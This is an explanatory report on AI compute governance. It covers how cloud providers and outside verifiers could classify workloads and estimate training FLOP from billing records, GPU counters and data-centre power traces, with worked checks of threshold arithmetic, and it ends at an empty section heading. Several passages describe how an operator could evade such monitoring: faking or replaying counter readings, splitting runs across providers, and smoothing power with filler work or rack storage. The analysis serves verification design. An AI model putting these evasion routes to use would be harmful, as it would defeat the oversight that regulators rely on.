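# Infrastructure-only versus combined telemetry for AI compute governance

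## What compute providers can measure and what thresholds count

Developers build large AI models on accelerators, chips made for AI arithmetic such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Many rent these chips from a compute provider, a company that owns or operates AI computing hardware and gives customers access to it. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are among the largest, and some developers, such as Meta, are in effect their own providers. A provider has to know which machines each customer holds, how busy they are, how much power they draw and how much traffic passes between them. Such measurements are called infrastructure telemetry, and a provider can take them without reading code, data or model weights (the numbers that a model learns).

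Application-level telemetry consists of records that software makes as it runs: training logs, model size, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed, traces of users' requests, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. Combined telemetry pairs infrastructure telemetry with either application-level telemetry or a declaration, which is a statement by the customer or operator of what work it ran. The operator is whoever controls the software and hardware being observed.

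Regulators are interested in these measurements because some rules impose duties based on the amount of computing behind a model. A compute threshold is a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) used to train one model. A rate in FLOP/s, a customer's monthly usage or the size of a data centre may suggest that someone is near the threshold, but none of them measures that total.

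Checking such a total from outside requires knowing what kind of work ran on the chips, how many operations it used, and which model those operations belong to. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) call sorting work into kinds "workload classification" and estimating operations "compute accounting". The question about the model is easy to overlook. They point out that the same accelerators over the same weeks could have carried one large training run, several small ones, or a model serving the public. The hardware bill might be identical in each case, and only the single large run might cross a threshold.

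A classifier will also make mistakes. Its false-positive rate is the share of permitted workloads that it wrongly flags, which matters a good deal if each flag could lead to a report to a regulator. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high in production.

### How training and inference load a chip

A language model is mostly a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A forward pass runs text through the stack to predict the next token. Inference, the use of a model to produce answers, consists only of forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error in the prediction, and then a weight update, which adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The cycle then repeats on new data.

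The backward pass needs roughly twice the FLOP of the forward pass. For a layer Y = XW, with input X and weights W, the forward pass computes one product, XW. The backward pass starts from G, the gradient of the error with respect to Y, and computes two. XᵀG gives the correction for the weights, and GWᵀ is passed to the layer below. Each takes about as many operations as XW. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) treat the extra energy this consumes as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to disguise training.

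The weight update involves little arithmetic but a lot of data movement. For each weight, the chip reads the current value, its gradient and usually one or two running averages, does a few calculations and writes the results back. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore expect memory bandwidth, the speed at which data move between the chip and its memory, to limit how fast the update runs. In their recordings of the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 GPU, the update causes a brief, deep dip, which is the feature that most clearly marks training. When many accelerators train one model together, they also have to pool their gradients before the update, so heavy traffic between machines recurs with each training cycle.

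Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once using dense matrix multiplication. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with a forward pass for each. Memory bandwidth also limits decode, as *History Rhymes* (2025) notes, because the chip must fetch the weights again for each step and does little arithmetic with them.

"Utilisation" can mean either the share of time in which an accelerator is running any work (busy-time utilisation) or the share of its peak FLOP/s that the work achieves (arithmetic utilisation). A GPU in decode may be busy nearly all the time while its arithmetic units are mostly idle, so treating busy-time utilisation as a measure of operations will overcount them, possibly by a lot.

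Developers usually call the large initial training run pre-training. Fine-tuning then refines the model on a smaller dataset. It repeats the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update, so on the hardware it differs from pre-training mainly in scale and duration. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular shortcut, updates only a small fraction of the parameters, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that its update step leaves a correspondingly shorter trace.

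### Reinforcement learning

The clear contrast between training and inference does not hold for reinforcement learning (RL), which developers now use heavily to teach finished models to reason. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the RL loop. The model, called the "policy", writes several answers to each task in a batch, a stage called the rollout. A checking program or another model scores the answers, the training software uses the scores to update the weights, and the new weights go back to the machines that write the next batch of answers.

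A large part of an RL training run is text generation, called rollout, which often uses the same software engines that serve paying users. Its share of the run depends mostly on answer length. Gholipour and colleagues measured rollout at 49% of the average step on tasks with fairly short production-style answers, and 58% when the answers contained longer reasoning. *RollPacker* (2025) reports about 70% for a 14-billion-parameter model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, while the training stage itself took 21–23%. *History Rhymes* reports more than 95% with answer limits of 32,000 tokens or more.

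Time is a poor guide to operations, though. In the step that *CTRL* (2026) describes, the learner runs a forward pass to compute reference probabilities for each response, then a forward and a backward pass through the policy. If a forward pass counts as one unit per token and a backward pass as two, each token takes one unit to generate and four to learn from. Generation is then a fifth of the operations, leaving aside prompts, scoring and any answers that the developer discards. An observer who measured only time would classify such a run as mostly inference, even though learning uses most of the FLOP.

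A rollout still differs from ordinary service to users. User requests arrive over time, whereas the trainer has a whole batch of tasks ready at the start of each step. In the synchronous form of the method, the trainer must also wait for the slowest answer, so GPU utilisation rises and falls with each step. *RollPacker* shows utilisation of the GPUs' processing cores peaking near 80% as the rollout begins and falling to zero on machines whose answers finish early. Engineers regard that idle time as waste and are working to remove it. *CTRL* runs training and rollout on the same GPUs concurrently, and *ROSE* (2026) moves rollouts onto GPUs that also serve users, so one chip can do inference for a customer and produce training data for a new model in the same period.

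Attribution also becomes harder. *Jet-RL* (2026) describes a common RL pipeline with four models: the policy, a reference model, a reward model and a critic. The last three each run their own forward passes. The reward model may be a language model that reasons at length before giving a score. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) reports a test in which the model being trained had 7 billion parameters and the reward model had 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Whether the reward model's operations count towards the trained model's total depends on the wording of the rule, but a power reading for the cluster will not separate the two models' operations.

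### What a provider has on file

Heim and colleagues sort the data a provider may hold into five categories. They use "node" to mean a single computer that may contain several accelerators, and "cluster" to mean a group of linked nodes.

| Category | Examples | Collected, as of 2024? | Can a customer falsify or mask it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it, yes |
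| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster-level | Power consumption, traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | By altering the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node-level | Use of accelerator cores and of memory bandwidth | By some providers | By altering the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload-level | Code, data, training settings | No, closed by design | Unclear |

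The table is based on six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and on privacy policies and other public material, not on an audit. Heim and colleagues note that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating and metering usage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also takes the view that the data already held by providers cover the core indicators.

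Infrastructure telemetry, as a regulator would use it, comes from the billing, cluster-level and node-level rows. Customer identity shows who is accountable but not what work they ran. The billing row deserves more attention than it tends to get because it is the one thing a customer cannot easily fake, since the provider itself decides which machines to hand over and for how long. It gives an upper bound on how much a customer could have computed with that provider, but it does not show what the customer actually did.

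Node-level data are more informative and less uniform. NVIDIA's GPUs report readings called NVML counters through a standard software library, the NVIDIA Management Library. Rahman and Tajdari use nine of them, read once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over the link between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Reading them does not measurably slow the work. But GPU utilisation measures how much of the time the GPU is busy, so none of the nine counts operations. The chip also has finer counters that track the arithmetic, but reading them with the profiling tool Nsight Compute adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, according to figures that Rahman and Tajdari cite. Heim and colleagues add that it would be unusual for a provider to collect operation counts on an individual customer, and that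 its terms of service would have to say so clearly.

The most direct sign of training would be that the weights in memory keep changing. They also list this as something one might observe, but mark it "not currently possible".

Workload-level data are off limits to providers because customers insist on it. Under the terms of service that Heim and colleagues cite, a provider will look at customer data only with permission, when maintaining the cluster requires it, or when the law does. Some processors now include a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can run software and produce evidence of what is running. A customer might one day use it to prove a fact about a training run without revealing anything else, but as of 2024 nobody had fully validated that in production. The boundary is also less clear than the table suggests, since some node-level metadata could expose details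 of a customer's data if a provider analysed them closely enough.

### How the type of service changes the view

The data a provider can collect depends on what it has rented out. The following account is based on Heim and colleagues and describes the 2024 market.

In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole physical machine and is responsible for all the software on it. The provider still controls the network and has billing records and any power-meter readings. Core utilisation and operation counts are difficult for the provider to collect, because the software that would read them belongs to the customer.

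A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a hypervisor, a layer of software the provider controls. The hypervisor keeps tenants apart and gives the provider privileged access to the node, which it can use to take measurements. The choice between bare metal and a hypervisor therefore determines who can read the counters, even when one customer has the servers to itself, as is usual for very large AI jobs.

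With managed AI services, the customer submits a job or sends prompts to a model, and the provider's own software runs the workload. The provider would therefore routinely have records such as tokens processed or model size, and the contract limits how it can use them. Heim and colleagues count these services as compute provision when the customer has enough freedom to define the work, but exclude those that only give access to a ready-made model.

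A developer with its own data centre has every category of data in the table, including the code. But because the provider and the customer are the same firm, there is no independent party between it and the regulator. For these developers, Heim and colleagues suggest bank-style supervision, whistleblower schemes or direct inspection.

### A provider watching a tenant, a verifier watching an operator

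Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two people who might want to hide training. A cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware, so the provider can trust its readings even if it distrusts the tenant. A hardware operator controls the entire software stack, and the party doing the checking is an outside regulator or a foreign government. (Their tenant fits a virtual machine better than a bare-metal rental, where the customer runs all the software and the provider has much less reason to trust a counter.)

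NVML counters alone are weak evidence against an operator, because software under the operator's control reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that this software could invent the values or replay a recording of a permitted job while a hidden one runs. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) also starts from the problem that current GPUs offer little telemetry an outsider can trust. For the operator case, Rahman and Tajdari assume that some hardware mechanism stops the operator from tampering with the readings, and their results hold there only if it does.

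The alternative is an external power meter, a sensor on the supply to a chip, rack or building, which means the verifier does not have to trust data reported by the monitored hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp clamp a current probe around the supply cables of one GPU. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulate the power of a whole facility. An external meter provides less detail, since a single stream of power readings replaces nine different streams. The verifier also needs physical access to the site.

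Declarations matter more when verifying international agreements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a Prover, who declares what its chips did, and a Verifier, who must establish that the declared work was as described and that there was no undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, sketch a possible accounting method: the data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, the verifier checks the entries, and the data centre then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. They expect that classifying workloads from power and similar external measurements would be difficult against a well-resourced state, but more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code, which would supply correctly labelled examples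 from the cluster under inspection.

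## Estimating compute from provider records

A provider can start estimating how much computing a customer has done from billing records, which show which accelerators the customer had and for how long. Multiplying the accelerator time by the manufacturer's published speed gives an upper limit. The provider then needs a utilisation figure, which it may have to guess, to turn that limit into an estimate. Working out the total for one model also requires information that billing records do not contain.

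### What the provider interviews show

The main evidence that providers can estimate compute comes from documents and interviews. Heim and colleagues rated compute accounting as feasible for large pre-training and inference workloads, with several methods available. They were slightly more cautious about workload classification, which they called "likely feasible" for the same workloads. According to their interviews, which covered large and small providers, companies often already use cluster-level and node-level measurements to understand customers' workloads and improve their services.

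Interviews like these are good evidence of what providers record, but much weaker evidence of how accurate an estimate based on those records would be. To test accuracy, a provider would have to estimate the total compute for a training run without the developer's help and compare the result with the developer's count. Heim and colleagues report no such test, so their verdict amounts to saying the inputs exist and the method is simple. The interviews also concerned ordinary commercial monitoring, where the customer usually has no reason to deceive the provider.

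The privacy policies that Heim and colleagues read describe what a provider may collect, which can differ from what it actually collects or keeps. They write that providers typically retain records for as long as the law or their own business requires. Detailed utilisation readings might be deleted sooner than invoices, so a regulator asking about a training run a year later could find only billing data.

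### Theoretical and empirical budgets

Heim and colleagues call the computing available to a customer over a period its "compute budget", and they describe two ways to estimate it. For the theoretical budget, the provider adds up the peak rates of the accelerators it allocated, then multiplies by the time the customer had them and by an assumed average utilisation. The empirical budget replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements from the hardware, such as core utilisation, instruction counts or memory traffic. If the provider cannot read the chip itself, it can use power and traffic between nodes instead, although power does not rise in proportion to the arithmetic done.

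Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, put the calculation in one line:

Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilisation must mean arithmetic utilisation, averaged over the same seconds used in the formula. Suppose a customer rents a GPU for 100 hours, runs work on it for 80 of them, and achieves 40% of peak while the work is running. That is equivalent to 32 hours at full speed. A provider that applied the 40% to all 100 billed hours would get 40 hours, which is 25% too high. The mistake is easy to make because billing systems record different kinds of time. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill on-demand nodes in units of seconds to hours but reserved nodes in units of days to months, and a reserved node may sit idle for part of that period.

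A customer's total compute, even if measured perfectly, is only an upper bound on the compute used for any single workload, because the customer decides how to divide it. Out of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, a customer might use 7 × 10²⁵ on one model, 5 × 10²⁵ on another and the rest on serving users, so no single workload would cross a threshold of 10²⁶. The total also includes failed runs and small experiments. More accurate counters would not solve this problem, because they count operations without recording which model they were for.

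Network records can tighten the bound somewhat. The layout of a cluster shows which nodes could have worked together on one job, and metered traffic in and out of the cluster suggests whether outside machines took part. If a customer's GPUs sit in three clusters that exchanged almost no data, the provider can reasonably treat them as three smaller budgets. (A developer could still train one model in the three clusters in turn, copying the weights across each time.)

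The bound can also fail in two ways. First, it covers only one provider, so a developer who trains a model partly elsewhere can cross a threshold without any single provider's records showing it. Pooling records is the direct remedy. Heim and colleagues also want providers to estimate the rate of computation, not just the total, because a customer who trains in stages at several providers may still be computing at a rate typical of a reportable run. Second, the theoretical budget is an upper bound only if the provider assumes 100% utilisation. With a lower figure, it is an estimate that an efficient customer may exceed.

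### The 60,000-GPU example

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need around 60,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach that level. They do not state the peak rate they used, and the usual rate does not give 10²⁶ operations with these figures.

Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper from NVIDIA, give the H100's peak for dense 16-bit arithmetic as 989 teraFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the formula gives:

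9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 7,776,000 × 60,000 ≈ 1.57 × 10²⁶

That is more than 1.5 times the threshold. At this peak rate, about 38,000 GPUs would reach the threshold in 90 days, or 60,000 GPUs in 57 days. The original example would give exactly 10²⁶ if the peak rate were about 630 teraFLOP/s, which does not match any of the H100 figures below. Heim and colleagues may have left a margin, but they do not explain the gap.

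The choice of peak rate needs some care. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, marked with an asterisk. According to a datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), this figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity the rate is half as large, or 989.5 teraFLOP/s, which confirms the dense figure. The product page also lists the number 989, but as the rate with sparsity for TF32, a format that keeps more digits and runs at half the speed of 16-bit arithmetic.

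The version of the card also matters, and the figures so far are for the SXM version. Another NVIDIA datasheet, which compares the SXM version with the slower PCIe one, lists the PCIe card at 1,513 teraFLOP/s with sparsity, or about 757 without. The 2024 datasheet lists 1,600 for the same card. The table shows how the example changes if everything else, including the 34%, stays the same.

| Peak rate used | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Total for 60,000 GPUs over 90 days |
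|---|---|---|
| TF32, dense, SXM | 495 | 0.78 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit, dense, PCIe | 757 | 1.20 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit, dense, SXM | 989 | 1.57 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit, with sparsity, SXM | 1,979 | 3.14 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit, dense, SXM | 1,979 | 3.14 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit, with sparsity, SXM | 3,958 | 6.28 × 10²⁶ |

The largest total is eight times the smallest, and the smallest is below the threshold. The rows that use a sparse rate are less plausible, because ordinary training uses dense arithmetic and a provider would probably use a sparse rate only by misreading the product page. The number format is a more serious uncertainty, because developers can do some or all of the matrix arithmetic in 8 bits and the bill will look the same.

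A utilisation figure can also be interpreted only if one knows which peak it refers to. A GPU doing 336 teraFLOP/s is at 34% of its dense 16-bit peak but 17% of its dense 8-bit peak. A provider that multiplies a default utilisation from 16-bit training by the 8-bit peak will double its estimate of the work done.

Even with the right peak, actual utilization can differ widely from the assumed 34%. Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of large GPU clusters inside NVIDIA and found that training jobs averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, when 35–50% would have been healthy. The 60,000 GPUs would produce 0.92 × 10²⁶ operations at 20% utilization, which is under the threshold, and 2.3 × 10²⁶ at 50%. A provider with only billing records could not distinguish the two cases.

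A cautious provider could assume 100% utilisation and the dense 8-bit peak, so that no ordinary run could exceed its estimate. About 6,500 H100s over 90 days would then put a customer over the 10²⁶ threshold, compared with 38,000 under the assumptions of the worked example. This would miss fewer runs above the threshold but flag more customers who were nowhere near it. Heim and colleagues expect any one provider to have few customers with enough hardware to train a frontier model, so the theoretical budget is useful for deciding whom to look at more closely, but it is a poor basis for declaring that someone has broken a rule.

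### Why busy time overcounts

Measuring utilisation instead of assuming it would improve the estimate, but the "GPU utilisation" figure in standard monitoring tools measures only busy time. A more detailed counter tracks how often each of the GPU's many processors is active, but as *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021) notes, it counts a processor as active even when all the work on it is waiting for data from memory.

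Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured how far the two kinds of utilisation can differ. They did almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU, using one GPU per run. They measured arithmetic utilisation with a common metric, Model FLOPs Utilization (MFU), which is the number of tokens processed per second, times the operations the model needs per token, divided by the GPU's peak rate. They varied the batch size (the number of text samples the model processes in each step), among other settings.

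With a batch size of one, MFU was about 1%, but busy-time utilisation on the NVIDIA cards was already 40–55%. With a batch size of 128, MFU reached 28–44% and busy-time utilisation had levelled off near 90%. The one AMD card, an MI210, showed 100% busy-time utilisation at every batch size because its counter registers only whether the chip is active.

Suppose an NVIDIA A100, whose 16-bit peak is 312 teraFLOP/s, runs for an hour with 50% busy time and 1% MFU. Using busy time in place of MFU in the formula gives 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, fifty times the correct figure of 1.1 × 10¹⁶. At the largest batch size, the same mistake inflates the total by a factor of roughly two to three. No single correction works for both cases, and a provider that cannot see the batch size cannot tell which case applies.

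These exact percentages will not carry over to a large cluster, because Enskat and Wiesner used models of at most 3 billion parameters and switched off the faster routines for one part of the calculation. Large training runs tend to keep their chips well supplied with work, so busy time probably overcounts their compute by a factor of two or three rather than fifty. That is still a large error. Using 90% busy time instead of 34% utilisation raises the estimate for the 60,000-GPU example to 4.2 × 10²⁶. Because an idle chip does no arithmetic, an estimate based on busy time and the right peak rate is still an upper bound.

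Some providers can get a better estimate from a different counter. Pedersen and colleagues estimate arithmetic utilisation from the activity of the GPU's tensor cores, which carry out matrix multiplication. They multiply the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active by the ratio of the chip's actual clock speed to its maximum, because the chip's published peak performance assumes the maximum speed. If the tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and the chip runs at 80% of its maximum speed, utilisation is 40%.

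They read both values through NVIDIA's monitoring software for data centres, without changing the customer's program and, they write, without slowing it down. Arithmetic can therefore be observed without Nsight Compute, the profiling tool whose large slowdown Rahman and Tajdari cite. In controlled tests of matrix multiplication, the estimate came within two percentage points of MFU after a correction for padding, the zeros that software adds when a matrix does not divide evenly into the blocks it works with. The hardware performs operations on those zeros that the model does not need.

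Across 608 production training jobs on H100s, the correlation between the counter-based estimate and the MFU reported by the jobs' own software was 0.78. Part of the disagreement came from errors in that software. One job on 288 GPUs reported an MFU of 54% when the counters indicated 26%, because its formula for counting operations did not fit the model's design. Application-level records can therefore be wrong by a factor of two without any intent to deceive.

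The tensor-core method cannot give a number of operations on its own, because the counter registers activity in the same way whatever the number format. A utilisation of 40% on an H100 could mean about 396 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic or about 792 in 8-bit, so the provider still has to find out which format the customer used. Some counters separate the formats, but Heim and colleagues thought it would be unusual to collect these operation counts on an individual customer. NVIDIA was also monitoring its own clusters, whereas a provider renting out bare-metal machines may be unable to read the counters at all.

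### Audits of cloud customers

Avellar and Grunewald propose to make this kind of accounting a routine requirement. They designed their "compute provisioning audits" for US export controls on AI chips, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS might, for instance, let a foreign cloud company buy American chips on condition that it supplies no more than a certain number of FLOP to customers outside the United States. Someone would then have to check how much each customer received.

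No such limit was in force when Avellar and Grunewald wrote. As of July 2026, the export rules did not directly regulate cloud access to chips. They argue that BIS could already impose restrictions as a condition of a chip licence. Congress was also considering a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to advanced computing where national security or foreign policy was at stake.

The audit would have four steps:

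1. The cloud provider collects its cluster allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period, and links them to each customer's identifier. It adds readings of utilisation or power draw if it has them.
2. It applies the accounting formula to each customer. If it cannot measure utilisation, it uses billed accelerator-hours with a default utilisation, or infers the total from power.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the result against the total accelerator-hours billed.
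4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total to BIS or to an accredited auditor, with billing and utilisation records as support.

The cloud provider performs all of these steps. Despite the name, an outside auditor's only role is to receive the report at the end, and the system for accrediting auditors does not exist yet.

A total for each customer suits an export limit better than a training threshold. If a rule limits how much computing a customer may receive, it does not matter how the customer divides it. A threshold on a single model is harder to apply because the report would list customers and not models, so a customer's total would give only an upper bound on the computing used for any one model. A 90-day training run could also finish months before the next report was due, and a run that spanned two reporting periods would appear as two smaller amounts.

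The default utilisation in the second step is a weak point because it makes the FLOP figure just accelerator-hours multiplied by a constant. Two customers with the same bill for the same chips would get the same total, however differently they had used the chips. The report would add no information to the invoice, though a figure in FLOP might suggest that someone had measured the operations performed. Avellar and Grunewald also don't specify which kind of utilisation a provider should use when it has readings. Providers that took the figure from a standard monitoring tool would overstate their customers' use, and by different amounts.

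Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge other weaknesses. Most of their proposed mechanisms depend partly on documents that the exporter or chip owner supplies and could falsify. A customer trying to evade a limit could spread its work over several providers, so they think the audits would probably need a platform for sharing information across providers. They also regard the method as fairly intrusive and suggest confining it to heavy users in high-risk jurisdictions. Some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of computing.

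They rate the audits as novel, relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness. On their scale, medium effectiveness means that the audits would provide meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around them. They say that these ratings reflect their own judgement and not empirical tests.

The check in the third step could catch a job that the provider had left out by mistake, but it would do little against deliberate falsification because the provider keeps both sets of records. BIS has one source of its own, the export licence applications and filings that give the number of chips shipped to each buyer. A company with 10,000 accelerators has about 44 million accelerator-hours to account for every six months, and an auditor could ask how many were sold, used in-house or left idle. The proposal does not include this comparison, which would make it harder for a provider to leave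 a large customer out of the report but would not reveal what any customer had computed.

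## Observations of clusters in operation

Billing records do not show what kind of work ran on a customer's chips, but power readings might. Most published readings from running clusters come from companies that wanted to fit more servers into a building or avoid disturbing the electricity grid. These companies already knew what each cluster was for, so their data show how training and inference differ, but not how often an outsider would mistake one for the other.

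### Microsoft's power measurements

*POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) examines the power use of language models in Microsoft's cloud to find out whether Microsoft could install more servers in a data centre than its fixed power budget would cover if they all peaked at once. The peer-reviewed version, *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on the measurements.

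On two test servers, each with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the study recorded each GPU's power and activity every 100 milliseconds. In the production clusters, it recorded the total power of a row of server racks every two seconds. Training on the test servers was limited to fine-tuning because few GPUs were available, so the study used the production data to check that the same patterns held at scale.

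| Production clusters | Training | Interactive inference |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power, as a share of the power set aside | 97% | 79% |
| Pattern over time | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term variations |
| Largest swing within two seconds, as a share of the power set aside | 37.5% | 9% |

For a row of 40 servers rated at 6.5 kilowatts each, the largest power swing would be nearly 100 kilowatts during training and about 23 kilowatts during inference.

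Total power draw during inference is steady because spikes on different servers rarely coincide. Power spikes while a model processes a prompt, often above the GPU's rated limit and usually for less than a second, then settles at a lower level while the model generates its answer token by token. Longer prompts raise the spike, while longer answers only prolong the lower-power phase. Users send requests at different times, so the spikes largely average out across a row of servers. In a large training run, the GPUs speed up and pause together, so their power swings add up.

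A single inference server can therefore peak as high as a training server, and the clearest difference appears only in the total for many machines. The row meter picks up coordination, which is not quite the same as training. A row of small, unrelated training jobs might look fairly smooth, while a large batch of inference that starts all at once, as in the rollout stage of reinforcement learning, might not. The inference clusters in the table served people waiting for replies, so the comparison leaves out the kinds of inference that are hardest to distinguish from training. Patel and colleagues also note that data centres commonly hosted both kinds of work on the same infrastructure, in which case a row's reading would mix the two.

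A GPU's power draw tracks its computation more closely in some phases of inference than in others. When Patel and colleagues ran BLOOM, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, the correlation between a GPU's power and the activity of its tensor cores was 0.84 during prompt processing but 0.14 during token generation. It is also hard to tell from power readings which model is running. For a simulation, Patel and colleagues used synthetic requests to open models to reproduce six weeks of power readings from a production inference cluster to within 3% on average.

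According to Patel and colleagues, a virtual machine with GPUs usually takes direct control of them, so the provider loses access to the driver that supplies the fast counter readings. The customer can still sample every 100 milliseconds, but the provider has to use slower channels outside the virtual machine, which take five seconds or more for a GPU, one to five seconds for a server and two seconds for a row. This limits the privileged access to the node that Heim and colleagues say the hypervisor gives the provider.

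### Power swings in large training runs

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes the power swings at a larger scale. Its readings come from a training job on racks of H100 GPUs. Each GPU draws close to its rated power while it computes, and power can fall almost to the idle level while the GPUs combine their gradients. Saving a checkpoint can cause a similar drop.

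The depth of the drop depends on the model and on how its software divides the work. On Patel and colleagues' test server, power at the end of each cycle fell to 75% of the rated level for RoBERTa (a small language model), 50% for GPT-NeoX and 20% for Flan-T5. RoBERTa also showed a smaller dip mid-cycle, between the forward and backward passes. A detector set to flag only deep drops could therefore miss some training jobs. Engineers also have a commercial reason to make the drops shallower, since a GPU is idle while it waits for data.

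At full scale, the swings can reach tens of megawatts in one data centre. *EasyRider*, a 2026 proposal for a new rack power supply, gives an 80% drop in power for an H100 and mentions jobs that use 50,000 GPUs. If that many GPUs, each drawing 700 watts, dropped by 80% at once, the load would fall by 28 megawatts. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) gives a range of 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts for training campuses and reports that some 2-gigawatt sites are already partly running.

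Swings this large may be detectable from outside the site. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 hertz. It notes that measurements from the newest data centres were not yet public, and uses modelled power profiles instead.

A monitor needs frequent enough readings to follow the pattern. In the H100 job that Choukse and colleagues analysed, most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. Following a regular cycle takes more than two readings per cycle, so a row meter that reports every two seconds can follow only cycles longer than four seconds. A GPU channel that reports every five seconds cannot follow any cycle in the 0.2 to 3 hertz range. Slow readings would still fluctuate, which may be enough to suggest training,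 but they would not show the length or shape of each cycle. The 100-millisecond readings would show both, but on a rented virtual machine they belong to the customer.

### How smoothing for the grid weakens the signal

Grid operators have to keep supply and demand in balance, but NVIDIA notes that generators can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. A load that pulses regularly can also damage equipment if it matches the natural frequency at which a turbine shaft vibrates or a long transmission line oscillates. Choukse and colleagues give an example of a limit a utility might impose on load variation between 0.1 and 20 hertz. That range covers all of the 0.2–3 hertz band in which their training job showed up, so meeting the limit would require the cluster's operator to suppress much of what a monitor would look for.

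The paper describes three ways to comply. The first is to give each GPU filler work whenever its activity falls. The paper's prototype, Firefly, runs extra matrix multiplications during the pauses and slows the main job by less than 5%. The second is a feature of NVIDIA's GB200 that limits how fast a GPU's power can change and keeps that power above a chosen minimum. The third is to put energy storage in each rack, which charges during the pauses and discharges when the GPUs are working hard.

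Choukse and colleagues write about the grid and do not discuss monitoring for AI governance, so the effects on a monitor in the table below are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Power reading at the GPU | Power reading upstream of the rack |
|---|---|---|
| Filler work | Swing mostly gone | Swing mostly gone |
| Power floor on the GPU | Swing reduced | Swing reduced |
| Storage in the rack | Swing still visible | Swing mostly gone |

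Some variation in power remains detectable even with the power floor. On the GB200, the floor can be no higher than 90% of rated power, while brief peaks can reach 110%. A job whose GPUs would otherwise swing between 20% and 100% could still vary by up to 20 percentage points, about a quarter of the original range. For a 100-megawatt job, that would be 20 megawatts. Adding storage could remove much of the remaining variation. *EasyRider* (2026) shows a prototype in which the rack's own power falls by 80% almost at once, while the power drawn from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes a power supply with a built-in filter and shows a training trace before and after filtering. With either design, the meter's position would matter a great deal, because a sensor between the power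 supply and the GPUs could still record swings that are smoothed out before they reach the grid.

Filler work is a bigger problem for compute accounting, because the GPU performs the extra operations. An estimate based on tensor-core activity, such as the one Pedersen and colleagues developed, would count them along with the training. Choukse and colleagues note that GPUs have no separate activity or power counters for each program, so a provider could not simply subtract the filler. A power floor would distort an estimate based on energy, though perhaps not by much. In Choukse and colleagues' simulation, a 90% floor raised the H100 job's energy use by 10.5%.

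Operators may also smooth their power draw to comply with their utility's rules, so a regulator that treated a flat power trace as a sign of concealment would flag some innocent companies. Smoothing would still leave some cruder signs of training, such as weeks of nearly constant high power without the daily rise and fall of a user-facing service, but a long batch of inference could produce those too.

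The same grid problem may lead operators to keep better internal records. Choukse and colleagues recommend that data centres monitor their power continuously with fast sensors and analyse its frequencies, so they can intervene before a dangerous oscillation builds up. An inspector with access to those readings could learn more than one with a meter at the substation, provided the operator had not altered them.

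### The MIT Supercloud classifiers

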